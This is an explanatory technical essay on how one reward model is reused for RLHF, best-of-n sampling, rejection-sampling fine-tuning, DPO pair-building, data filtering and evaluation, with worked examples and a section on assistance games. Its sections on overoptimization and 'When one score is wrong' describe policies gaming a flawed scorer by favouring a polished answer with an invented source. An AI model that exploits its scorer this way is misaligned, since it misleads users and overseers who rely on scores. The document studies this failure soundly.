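# Reusing one reward model for training, answer selection, data filtering and evaluation

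## Reward models, policies and assistance games

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score for the answer's quality. Developers train it on judgments by humans or other AI systems because nobody can write a formula by hand for what makes an answer good. The score was first used as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method behind OpenAI's InstructGPT in 2022 and, soon after, ChatGPT. But a trained reward model is a separate network with its own weights, and it can score any text. Developers can therefore also use it to pick the best of several answers, sort training data or grade another company's model, and they can publish it for others to use.

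A single reward model may not do all of these jobs well. Research on assistance games takes a different approach to building helpful machines. In an assistance game, the machine learns what a person wants and helps that person in one continuous process, and the result does not obviously contain a separate scorer that anyone could reuse elsewhere.

### Policies and preference pairs

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to every available action in each situation. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) uses a thermostat as a simple example: "turn the heater on below 70°F, otherwise leave it off". For a language model, the situation is the prompt and the action is the whole answer, so the policy is the model that writes the answers. The reward model is a second network that scores those answers. The two are easy to confuse, partly because both usually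 start as copies of the same language model.

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each made up of two answers to one prompt and a label marking which is better. The label can come from a person or an AI system. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes an early project that used both, with people judging which answers were helpful and a language model judging which were harmless. The label doesn't show how good either answer is, or usually how much better the preferred one is. Some annotators record the strength of their preference, but Lambert reports that the common practice is to discard it. Meta used preference strength to train the reward models for Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains.

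### From pairs to scores

Turning "this one is better" into a number takes an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. Write $r(x, y)$ for the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. The probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ is then

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

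Suppose the first answer scores 2 and the second scores 1. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the model implies a $7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72) \approx 73\%$ chance that a person prefers the first answer. Equal scores would imply 50%, and a gap of 3 points about 95%.

Training runs this in reverse. The developer has the choices and wants the scores, so the network's weights shift until the labels in the data become as probable as possible. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, the loss on a single pair is

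$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

In the example, if the label agrees with the scores, the loss is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If the person chose the second answer, the loss is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$, and the update is much larger and pushes the two scores towards each other. The change to the language model is small. In the standard design Lambert describes, engineers add one linear layer that maps the network's internal state at the end of the answer to a single number.

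This loss depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. Scores of 102 and 101 imply the same 73% chance that the first answer is preferred as scores of 2 and 1. Because the loss never compares answers to different prompts, adding 10 points to every answer to cooking prompts and none to answers to law prompts would leave it unchanged. A score of 5 on one prompt and 3 on another therefore need not mean that the first answer is better. This doesn't affect a choice between answers to one question, but it can distort a ranking of training examples from different prompts.

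The formula also assumes that all the choices reflect a single scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of scores fits. Lambert treats Bradley–Terry as an approximation that often works well, which seems reasonable.

### The RLHF pipeline

RLHF starts from a language model that can already follow instructions and adds two stages. In the first, developers collect preference pairs and fit a reward model to them. In the second, the policy writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted policy. Answers in this stage are called on-policy because they come from the model being trained, while answers from any other source are off-policy.

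Lambert gives rough sizes for the InstructGPT recipe: about 10,000 examples to teach instruction-following, about 100,000 prompts with comparisons for the reward model, and another 100,000 prompts for the reinforcement learning. Standard RLHF is simpler than most reinforcement learning because each answer gets one score for the whole text, and the next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of that answer. A thermostat's action, by contrast, changes the next temperature it measures.

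The second stage does not chase the score alone. It maximises

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from. The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. The second subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting point. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another; it is zero when the two match, and it grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model would rarely have given. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the price of that movement.

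For example, if the starting model gives two answers equally often, one with a score of 2 and the other with a score of 1, the best policy with no penalty always gives the first answer. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives it 73% of the time, because beyond that point the divergence penalty grows faster than the expected score. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy gives it more than 99.9% of the time.

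The reward model's score is a proxy for quality, based on a finite set of comparisons. An unconstrained policy can therefore drift towards answers that the reward model rates highly and people do not. Past some point, raising the score further stops improving true quality or may even lower it. This is called overoptimization, and the most common guard against it is the KL penalty, which limits how far the policy can move towards the reward model's errors but does not correct them.

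RLHF no longer dominates the training of language models as it did in early 2023. The online edition of Lambert's RLHF Book describes it as one part of a longer sequence that also includes reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the policy directly on preference pairs. The policy's probabilities then imply a score for each answer. These scores are usable but, according to Zhong and colleagues, generally worse for ranking answers than those of a model trained for the purpose.

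### Four kinds of grader

A scalar reward model, trained with the loss above, outputs only a number. A generative reward model is a language model trained to write out a judgment before it gives a score or ranking. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to grade answers, with no special training as a reward model. A verifier is a program, such as a unit test for code, that checks whether an answer is correct.

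The literature uses these terms more loosely. Zhong and colleagues classify both prompted and specially trained judges as generative reward models, and several papers call a trained network that predicts correctness a "verifier". The distinctions matter because the graders can fail in different ways. A unit test can be incomplete, but it doesn't score an answer higher for being long. An LLM judge may well do so, which is presumably why the prompt for MT-Bench, an early benchmark for chat models, tells the judge to ignore the length and order of the two answers. The prompt also asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or tie.

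Verifiers also work on fewer tasks, since no program can check whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so developers often combine them with other graders. According to Lambert, the final round of reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model, uses verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and preference reward models for general requests.

### Assistance games

The approaches above use one component to learn what people like and another to act on the result. Rohin Shah, a research scientist at DeepMind, described the alternative in an interview with Chauhan, who hosts a podcast on reinforcement learning. In his example, a robot has to bake a pie for Alice while she is unreachable at the office. It does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry, and if each is equally likely, a guess succeeds one time in three. But all three pies use the same crust, so a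 good assistant makes the crust now, asks Alice which filling she wants when she comes home, and then finishes the pie. Finding out what Alice wants is one step in this plan, so a system that must settle on an estimate of her wishes before acting cannot form it.

An assistance game makes the situation precise. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the best-known formal version. There are two players, a person and a robot. Both receive the same reward at every step,

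$$R(s, a^{H}, a^{R}; \theta),$$

which depends on the state of the world $s$, the person's action $a^H$, the robot's action $a^R$ and a hidden parameter $\theta$ that encodes what the person wants. The person knows $\theta$. The robot begins with only a probability distribution over its possible values, and it learns more by watching what the person does. In the kitchen, $\theta$ is the filling; in a programming task, it could be the set of tests that the finished code should pass.

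A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that together earn the highest expected total reward. Because the two share a reward, the person has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without teaching or learning being added as separate goals. Theorists usually reserve "joint policy" for the whole pair. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, by Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, defines it as a map from the hidden state to a pair of actions. An engineer would deploy only the robot's half, because the other half is the person's own behavior. The robot's half is the joint assistance policy, a rule that learns the person's goals while acting on them. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained such an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft. Their paper, *AssistanceZero*, defines the policy as a function that takes the history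 of states and actions so far and returns a probability for each possible next action.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell told Filan (2021), the host of a podcast on AI risk research, that assistance games are primarily an analytical tool, and that they provide targets but not a method for reaching them.

### The contrast in question

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The answer can come from anywhere, including the policy in training, a competitor's model, a person or an old web page. A joint assistance policy takes its current situation and returns its own next action, so it has no input for someone else's answer. On this view, an assistance game produces only an assistant, without the separate, reusable reward model that RLHF produces.

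A reward model will return a number for any answer, but the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't guarantee that the number is meaningful for answers unlike those in the training pairs. Scoring single actions can also be hopeless in some settings. In the game Laidlaw and colleagues use, more than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear how anyone would judge a step left against a step up. For assistance games, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that an optimal robot needs to track only the current state and its belief about $\theta$, which represents what the person wants. That belief looks much like what a reward model stores, and it might be possible to extract it. In the interview with Chauhan, Shah separates the question of how developers train a system from the question of what the system then does, and says that training on human feedback could produce a system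 that behaves like the pie-baking robot.

Reward models have five main uses: reinforcement learning; best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scored of several answers; rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which trains the policy to imitate its own highest-scored answers; data filtering, which keeps or drops existing training examples by score; and evaluation of other models. This section groups the evidence on how well one model serves all five by type, because some types deserve more trust than others. It covers mathematical results, developers' reports on their own systems, benchmarks and audits, and controlled experiments, and then discusses assistance games.

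## How one score serves training, selection, filtering and evaluation

The five uses of a reward model differ in where the answers come from, what developers do with the scores, and whether the use requires extra computation once, during training, or again on every query. The same uses apply to AI agents. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), a benchmark for scorers that grade an agent's whole sequence of actions, lists data filtering, best-of-n selection and reinforcement learning among their uses.

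A small example makes the uses comparable. Suppose a policy can give only four answers to a prompt, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The reward model scores them 0, 1, 2 and 3, so the policy gives its best-scored answer least often. Its mean score is

$$0.4 \times 0 + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 2 + 0.1 \times 3 = 1.0.$$

A real language model can give an astronomical number of answers, but the formulas are the same.

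### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers, scores them and updates the policy. Each round needs new answers because the old ones came from an earlier version of the policy.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, compares each answer with others to the same prompt by subtracting the group's mean score from the answer's score and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If the policy happens to give A, B, C and D once each, the mean is 1.5 and the four results are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. A negative result pushes an answer's probability down, and a positive one pushes it up. Adding 10 points to every score on this prompt would leave these results unchanged, so the arbitrary offsets that the Bradley–Terry loss allows don't affect GRPO.

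The older proximal policy optimization (PPO) gets its baseline from an extra network called a value model. PPO therefore needs four models during training: the policy, the frozen reference copy, the reward model and the value model (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*).

The objective, mean score minus a KL penalty, has an exact solution. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give it as

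$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

In words, take each answer's starting probability, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and divide by the total so that the results add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective and rearrange:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

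The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is a penalty that disappears only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

With $\beta = 1$, the four products in the example are 0.40, 0.82, 1.48 and 2.01, and they sum to 4.70. Dividing by that sum gives probabilities of 0.09, 0.17, 0.31 and 0.43. The mean score rises from 1.0 to 2.08, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is 0.54. The objective is therefore about 1.55, which matches the formula's value of $\log 4.70$.

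Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ this way for a real model, because the sum runs over every possible text. Training approaches the solution by sampling, but may not reach it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes the solution as an updated belief, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A network of fixed design may not be able to represent that updated distribution exactly, in which case the goal of training is the nearest distribution the network can represent.

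The extra computation happens during training. Liu and colleagues give the number of scorings as iterations × prompts × answers per prompt. A hypothetical run with 500 updates, 128 prompts per update and 8 answers per prompt would generate and score 512,000 answers, and each update also takes computation to change the weights. After training, the developer can switch the reward model off, and each user query requires only one generated answer, as it did before.

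### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling leaves the weights alone. For each query the policy draws n answers, the reward model scores them all, and the user sees the one with the highest score. If no two answers have the same score, the probability of returning answer $y$ is

$$\pi^{(n)}(y \mid x) = F(y)^n - F^{-}(y)^n,$$

where $F(y)$ is the starting policy's chance of an answer that scores no higher than $y$, and $F^{-}(y)$ is its chance of one that scores strictly lower. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive this from a simple observation: the best of n draws is at or below a given level only if all n draws are.

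In the example with n = 4, best-of-n returns D with probability $1 - 0.9^4 \approx 0.34$, C with probability $0.9^4 - 0.7^4 \approx 0.42$, B with 0.21 and A with 0.03. The mean score is again 2.08, so best-of-4 does about as well here as the ideal reinforcement-learning solution. But the two distributions differ. Best-of-n uses only the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also takes account of the gaps between them. Replacing D's score of 3 with 300 would leave best-of-4's choices unchanged but make the reinforcement-learning solution return D almost every time.

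Best-of-n also moves the distribution of answers away from the starting policy, even though no weight changes. For years researchers calculated this movement as $\log n - (n-1)/n$. Beirami and colleagues proved that the expression is only an upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi^{(n)} \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big) \le \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 4 the bound is 0.64, and the true divergence in the example is 0.59. The gap can be much larger. With two equally likely answers, the divergence cannot exceed $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ however many samples the policy draws, while the bound passes 3.6 at n = 100 and keeps growing. The bound is accurate when each answer is so improbable that the same one rarely appears twice among the n draws. This is usually true of long free-form text but not of multiple-choice answers.

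Some researchers still treat the bound as an equality. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses it to convert KL budgets from 0 to 5 into sample sizes from 1 to 405. The error is probably small for open-ended chat answers. Because the bound grows only with the logarithm of the sample size, a developer who wants to reach a KL of 5 needs about 400 answers to each query.

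Best-of-n requires n generations and n scorings for every query. Best-of-4 generates three extra answers per query, so after about 171,000 queries it would have used as many extra generations as the hypothetical training run above (512,000), not counting the compute for updating weights. Best-of-n therefore suits a developer who has few queries or can't change the model, while training takes less compute once traffic is high enough.

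The developer also has to choose n. A larger n is not always better, because it gives the reward model more chances to pick an answer it has overrated. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the true value of best-of-n for many values of n from one shared pool of samples. The developer can then take the n with the highest estimate. A more cautious rule accounts for uncertainty in the estimates by picking the n whose improvement over the starting policy has the highest lower confidence bound.

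The n answers can also depend on one another. *On the Limits of Test-Time Compute* (Yu, Di and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant in which the policy writes answers one after another, and any answer that scores above a threshold is added to the prompt, where it influences later attempts. Yu and colleagues prove that this can take fewer samples than ordinary best-of-n, assuming the model's training text is a mixture of several sources with different styles. The drawback is a longer wait, because each attempt depends on the ones before it, while a developer can generate independent answers in parallel.

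### Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning applies the same sampling and scoring to a fixed set of training prompts. The developer keeps the top answers and trains the policy to imitate them, using the ordinary instruction-tuning loss. In the example, a policy that learned to imitate the best of four answers perfectly would match the best-of-4 distribution, with its mean score of 2.08, while generating only one answer per query.

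Developers can select the best answer to each prompt or the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. *Rejection Sampling*, a chapter of Lambert's online RLHF Book, compares these methods on five prompts with four scored answers each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five highest scores overall gives 0.9, 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, a slightly better average, but selects two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. Since scores on different prompts need not be comparable, the fifth prompt may have dropped out only because the reward model gives low scores to answers to that kind of prompt.

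Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods in preference fine-tuning. The code that accompanies the chapter pairs each run that selects answers by reward with a control run that selects the same number at random. If the reward-selected run does no better than the control, the reward model has contributed nothing useful on those prompts, and any improvement came from the extra training.

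A related approach, best-of-n distillation, trains the policy to match the whole best-of-n distribution. *Faster WIND* (2024) explains that this avoids the compute needed to draw n samples at every query, and that the process can be repeated from the improved policy. Training with large n still takes a lot of compute. *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models* (2024), which trains a policy to do well under best-of-n, notes that a direct implementation must draw n samples for each gradient update and then discard them. It uses distillation to avoid this.

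*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (Dai and Du, 2026) explains that searching with a scorer at query time and fine-tuning a policy towards that scorer both aim for the same target distribution, but fine-tuning moves the search computation into training. The paper adds that keeping the scorer and policy separate lets a developer who changes the goal swap the scorer without retraining the policy.

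### Preference pairs for DPO

Developers often use a reward model to make training data for direct preference optimization, although the method does not require one. The policy samples several answers to each prompt and the reward model scores them. The developer then saves the highest-scored answer as "chosen" and a lower-scored one as "rejected", and uses these pairs in place of human labels.

The loss comes from the exact solution above. Solving it for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley–Terry formula takes the difference. What remains contains only probabilities that the developer can compute:

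$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right).$$

The example matches the algebra. The starting policy produces D a quarter as often as A, and the reinforcement-learning solution produces D about five times as often as A. The ratio has grown by a factor of about 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3, the difference between their scores.

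Each update makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one, and the update is larger when the policy ranks the rejected answer higher. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) shows that if the pairs contain no high-reward answers, the loss does not directly make such answers more likely. This is a reason to draw many samples, since the best of them is then more likely to have a high reward.

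However, drawing many samples can make a model worse if the rejected answer is always the lowest-scored one. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) drew between 5 and 200 answers per prompt from four Llama and Mistral models. They trained each model to prefer the highest-scored answer to the lowest-scored one, then tested it on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. Drawing more samples generally did not improve the models and often made them worse.

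To find out why, Xiao and colleagues picked seven positions in each prompt's range of scores, from lowest to highest, and trained on all 21 possible pairings. The best rejected answer usually scored about two standard deviations below the mean, which is low but not the lowest of 200. For one Llama model, pairing such an answer with one two standard deviations above the mean gave a length-controlled win rate of 48.18%, about 3 percentage points better than the conventional recipe. Pairs whose scores were too close did badly, with a win rate of 34.63% when the preferred answer was two standard deviations above the mean and the rejected answer was one above.

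Of the six datasets that Xiao and colleagues compared, the one that paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest-scoring one had the lowest training loss but not the best results. This is probably because the worst answer is so easy to recognise that the policy learns little from rejecting it. They propose taking the best of all n answers as chosen and the worst of a random five as rejected. With this method, increasing n improved results up to a point.

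Developers also add thresholds. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), which documents a Japanese family of language models, describes building pairs of answers using an LLM judge with a ten-point scale. For helpfulness data, the developers kept a pair only if the best answer scored above 6 and led the worst by at least 2 points. They also dropped pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other, so that the policy would not simply learn to write longer answers.

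For DPO, the developer generates n answers per training prompt and scores them with the reward model, all just once. The gradient updates don't use the reward model, and the developer can reuse the preference pairs. However, the pairs become outdated as the policy changes, because answers that were on-policy when the reward model scored them become off-policy.

### Filtering by threshold or rank

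Data filtering often uses existing examples, perhaps written by people or another model, instead of sampling new ones. The reward model scores each example, and the developer keeps those above a threshold, or the top k, and trains on those. Suppose a developer has a large collection of answers from the example policy and keeps only those with scores of 2 or more. This leaves C and D in their original two-to-one proportion. The mean score of the kept data is 2.33, the highest so far, but the filter discards 70% of the samples, so a developer who needs 1,000 examples must start with about 3,300.

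A policy that imitated this data perfectly would have a KL divergence of 1.20 from the starting policy, roughly twice that of the reinforcement-learning solution or best-of-4. Filtering gains less score than reinforcement learning does at a similar divergence. With $\beta = 0.6$, the reinforcement-learning solution reaches a mean score of 2.56 at a slightly smaller divergence of 1.15. A threshold treats all the answers above it alike, so it does not favor D over C.

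A threshold's meaning depends on the scale. *FineInstructions* (2026), which turns web documents into training questions and answers, keeps pairs that a small judge model scores at 4 or 5 out of 5. Its rubric describes the scale in words, so a 4 is meant to be the same standard on every prompt. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) similarly uses 8 as the pass mark for a prompted evaluator of coding agents.

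Scores from a model trained on preference pairs have no such anchor. *LLMSR@XLLM25* (2025) keeps reasoning examples if a reward model scores them above zero, but zero is a natural threshold only if training gave it a meaning. Developers sometimes shift the scores to average zero, as Rafailov and colleagues note, and a score above zero then at least means "better than average".

A rank-based rule avoids having to choose a fixed score threshold. *RewardDS* (2025), a method for training on synthetic data in place of private records, takes the top-scoring fraction of its examples and uses the lowest score in that fraction as the threshold for later rounds. But ranking doesn't make scores comparable across different prompts. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (2025) filters prompts by sampling several answers to each and using the lowest reward score as the prompt's score. A single threshold for all prompts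 changed the mix of topics, because some topics scored higher than others. The method therefore compares prompts only within small groups generated from the same examples, and keeps the highest-scored prompt in each group.

Filtering an existing dataset takes the least compute of the four uses, because the reward model scores each example once and nothing new has to be generated. The developer filters the data only once, however many models later train on it.

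### Evaluation by mean score or win rate

In evaluation, each model answers the same test prompts and the reward model scores the answers, but the scores don't change the policy or the data. A developer can then report each model's mean score, or the win rate, which is the share of prompts on which one model's answer scores higher than another's, counting a tie as half a win.

If two models answer the same prompts, offsets between prompts cancel in both the comparison of mean scores and the win rate. But the mean gives more weight to prompts with widely spread scores, while the win rate weights every prompt equally. Measured by the reward model in the example, the reinforcement-learning solution has a mean score of 2.08, compared with 1.0 for the starting policy, and a win rate of 77% against that policy. Best-of-4 has a win rate of 78%, close to the maximum of 80% for n = 4. Beirami and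 colleagues prove that best-of-n wins at most $n/(n+1)$ of comparisons with its starting policy.

Evaluation requires generating and scoring one response per test prompt for each model, which takes little enough computation to repeat during training. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly documented training recipe, tracked the mean score on held-out prompts every five steps, using the same open reward model that supplied the training reward. Held-out prompts can show whether a policy has merely learned to handle its training prompts, but not whether it has learned to exploit the scorer, because the scorer is the same.

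### What the scoring itself costs

Liu and colleagues collected reported speeds for scalar and generative reward models. In one comparison, a scalar model scored 1,000 samples in 18.7 seconds and a generative one took 92.5 seconds. In another, the scalar model took less than a tenth of a second per task, while the generative one took more than ten seconds because it generated thousands of tokens before producing a score. That delay may be acceptable when evaluating 500 answers. But at ten seconds each, scoring the 512,000 answers in the hypothetical training run would take about 1,400 hours, so the developer would have to spread the work over many machines. Liu and colleagues suggest using a scalar model for most candidates and a generative one only for uncertain or important cases.

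Scoring with a small scalar reward model takes much less compute than reinforcement learning. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (2026) used about 2,950 GPU-hours for its reinforcement learning runs, and fewer than 100 in total for separate scoring and sampling plus the training of all the reward models. The study needed many reinforcement learning runs, so its ratio will not hold everywhere, but it helps explain why developers reuse a reward model once they have one.

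### When one score is wrong

So far the example has assumed that the scores are right. Suppose instead that the reward model is wrong about D, which scores 3 but is really worth −1, perhaps because it is a polished answer with an invented source. The procedures would behave as before, because they use only the scores. The table shows what the results would really be worth. The last column assumes the mistake is about C instead, so C is worth −1 and D is worth 3.

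| Procedure | A | B | C | D | Mean score | True mean if D is worth −1 | True mean if C is worth −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Reinforcement learning, β = 1 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.08 | 0.37 | 1.14 |
| Best-of-4 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 2.08 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Keep scores of 2 or more | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 1.00 | 0.33 |

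With the mistake on D, reinforcement learning leaves the policy worse than it was at the start, while best-of-4 improves it a little and filtering improves it the most. Reinforcement learning does badly because it responds to the size of D's score, and the resulting policy gives D 43% of the time. Filtering ignores the difference between scores of 2 and 3, which makes it inefficient at raising the score but protects it here. With $\beta = 0.6$, reinforcement learning moves about as far from the starting policy as filtering does, but its true mean is −0.09.

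Filtering isn't safer in general. If the mistake is on C, the order reverses, with reinforcement learning doing best and filtering falling below the starting policy because two-thirds of the kept data is now bad. Even with the mistake on D, a stricter filter that kept only scores of 3 would keep only D, giving a true mean of −1. The damage from an error depends on where it falls in the range of scores and how strongly the procedure favours that part of the range.

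In best-of-n, n controls how strongly selection favors high scores. With the mistake on D, the true mean rises from 0.60 with a single sample to 0.78 with two or three, then falls to 0.70 with four, 0.23 with eight and −0.45 with sixteen. The mean score rises throughout, from 1.0 to 2.81. In reinforcement learning, the penalty weight $\beta$ has a similar role. A heavier penalty of $\beta = 2$ would bring the true mean back to 0.60, no better than the starting policy, while the mean score would still rise to 1.55.

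The same error produces wrong labels in preference pairs. The reward model marks D, the worst of the four answers, as chosen whenever it is paired with any other answer. If the developer draws two answers per prompt, about 26% of the usable pairs are backwards. If the developer draws more answers and pairs the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one, the share is 36% with four answers and 81% with sixteen, because a larger draw is more likely to include D.

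Real reward models can also perform similarly in one use but differently in another. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026), three reward models gave similar results in best-of-n, but PPO training against two of them quickly led to worse policies.

Evaluation with the same reward model would not reveal the problem. Because the model misrates D, the developer would see the reinforcement-learning policy's mean score rise from 1.0 to 2.08 and its win rate against the starting policy reach 77%. But the policy's true mean has fallen from 0.60 to 0.37, and an accurate judge would give it a win rate of 44%. A different scorer would catch the decline if it rated D correctly, but one trained on the same preference pairs might well have learned the same mistake.

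## Mathematical results on what each use requires

Two reward models can fit the same preference data equally well and still give different results in use. Best-of-n sampling only requires a model to rank the answers to each prompt correctly. Filtering a dataset also requires scores that are comparable across prompts. Reinforcement learning requires scores that are far enough apart on the answers the policy is likely to give. Training on preference pairs doesn't guarantee that scores will be comparable across prompts or far enough apart.

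### A constant for every prompt

Take any reward model $r(x,y)$ and add a number $c(x)$ that depends on the prompt but not on the answer:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x).$$

$r$ and $r'$ give the same score gap between any two answers to the same prompt, so they have the same Bradley–Terry loss, however many such pairs the developer collects. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) points out that the two models also have the same pairwise accuracy and make the same best-of-n choices. But they can select different answers from a pool that covers many prompts.

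Suppose a developer has two answers to a question about a recipe and two to a question about a contract. Reward model 1 scores all four correctly. Reward model 2 gives the same scores, except that it adds 4 points to each contract answer.

| Answer | True quality | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, better answer | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recipe, worse answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contract, better answer | 2 | 2 | 6 |
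| Contract, worse answer | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Both models score the better answer to each question 2 points higher, so both give it an 88% chance of being preferred, with a loss of 0.13 per pair. Best-of-2 returns the same answers and DPO gets the same preference pairs with either model. In reinforcement learning, the extra 4 points multiply the weight of every contract answer by $e^{4/\beta}$, and dividing by the total weight cancels that factor.

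If the developer filters the data by keeping the two highest-scored answers, Model 1 selects the better answer to each question, with an average quality of 2.5. Model 2 selects both contract answers, and their average quality of 1 is worse than the 1.5 expected from picking at random. Comparing raw scores across prompts is just as misleading in evaluation. Model 2 gives the contract answers an average score of 5 and the recipe answers an average score of 2, although the recipe answers are better on average.

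Policy gradient methods, which include PPO and GRPO, adjust the policy to raise its expected score. These methods subtract a baseline from each score. *MMR1* (2025), which describes a method for training models to reason about images and text, explains that this leaves the expected gradient unchanged if the baseline depends only on the prompt, and that gradient estimates from a few samples are least noisy when the baseline is the prompt's mean score.

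Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, use a similar subtraction to remove the ambiguity altogether. From each score they subtract the average score of a fixed policy's answers to the same prompt. This doesn't change which policy is optimal. If the fixed policy gives the two answers to each question equally often, both models in the table now give +1 to the better answers and −1 to the worse ones. The models agree, but their scores no longer show that the better recipe answer is better than the better contract answer.

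Developers could also collect comparisons between answers to different prompts. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory does not require the two answers in a pair to share a prompt. If people compared recipe answers with contract answers, the loss would penalise Model 2 for its extra 4 points. The paper also shows that if quality is normally distributed within each prompt, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than answers to the same prompt, which can make the labels more reliable. That assumes people can judge such pairs consistently, which seems doubtful when the answers have little in common.

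### What real models do with the free constant

The loss doesn't justify comparing raw scores across prompts, but a trained network still outputs some level for each prompt, and that level may be informative. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested this with six released reward models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used 378 prompts from HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated four answers to each prompt for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Each model selected the 30% of all answers that it scored highest. The selected answers had average human ratings between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings.

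The researchers then subtracted from each score the mean score of twelve separately generated answers to the same prompt. This left every within-prompt ranking unchanged but lowered the average rating of the selected answers for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six were trained only on pairwise preferences, so their loss did not train them to get the overall level of scores for each prompt right. Their raw scores still contained useful information about that level, perhaps because one network scores every prompt and some signs of a good answer are the same across prompts.

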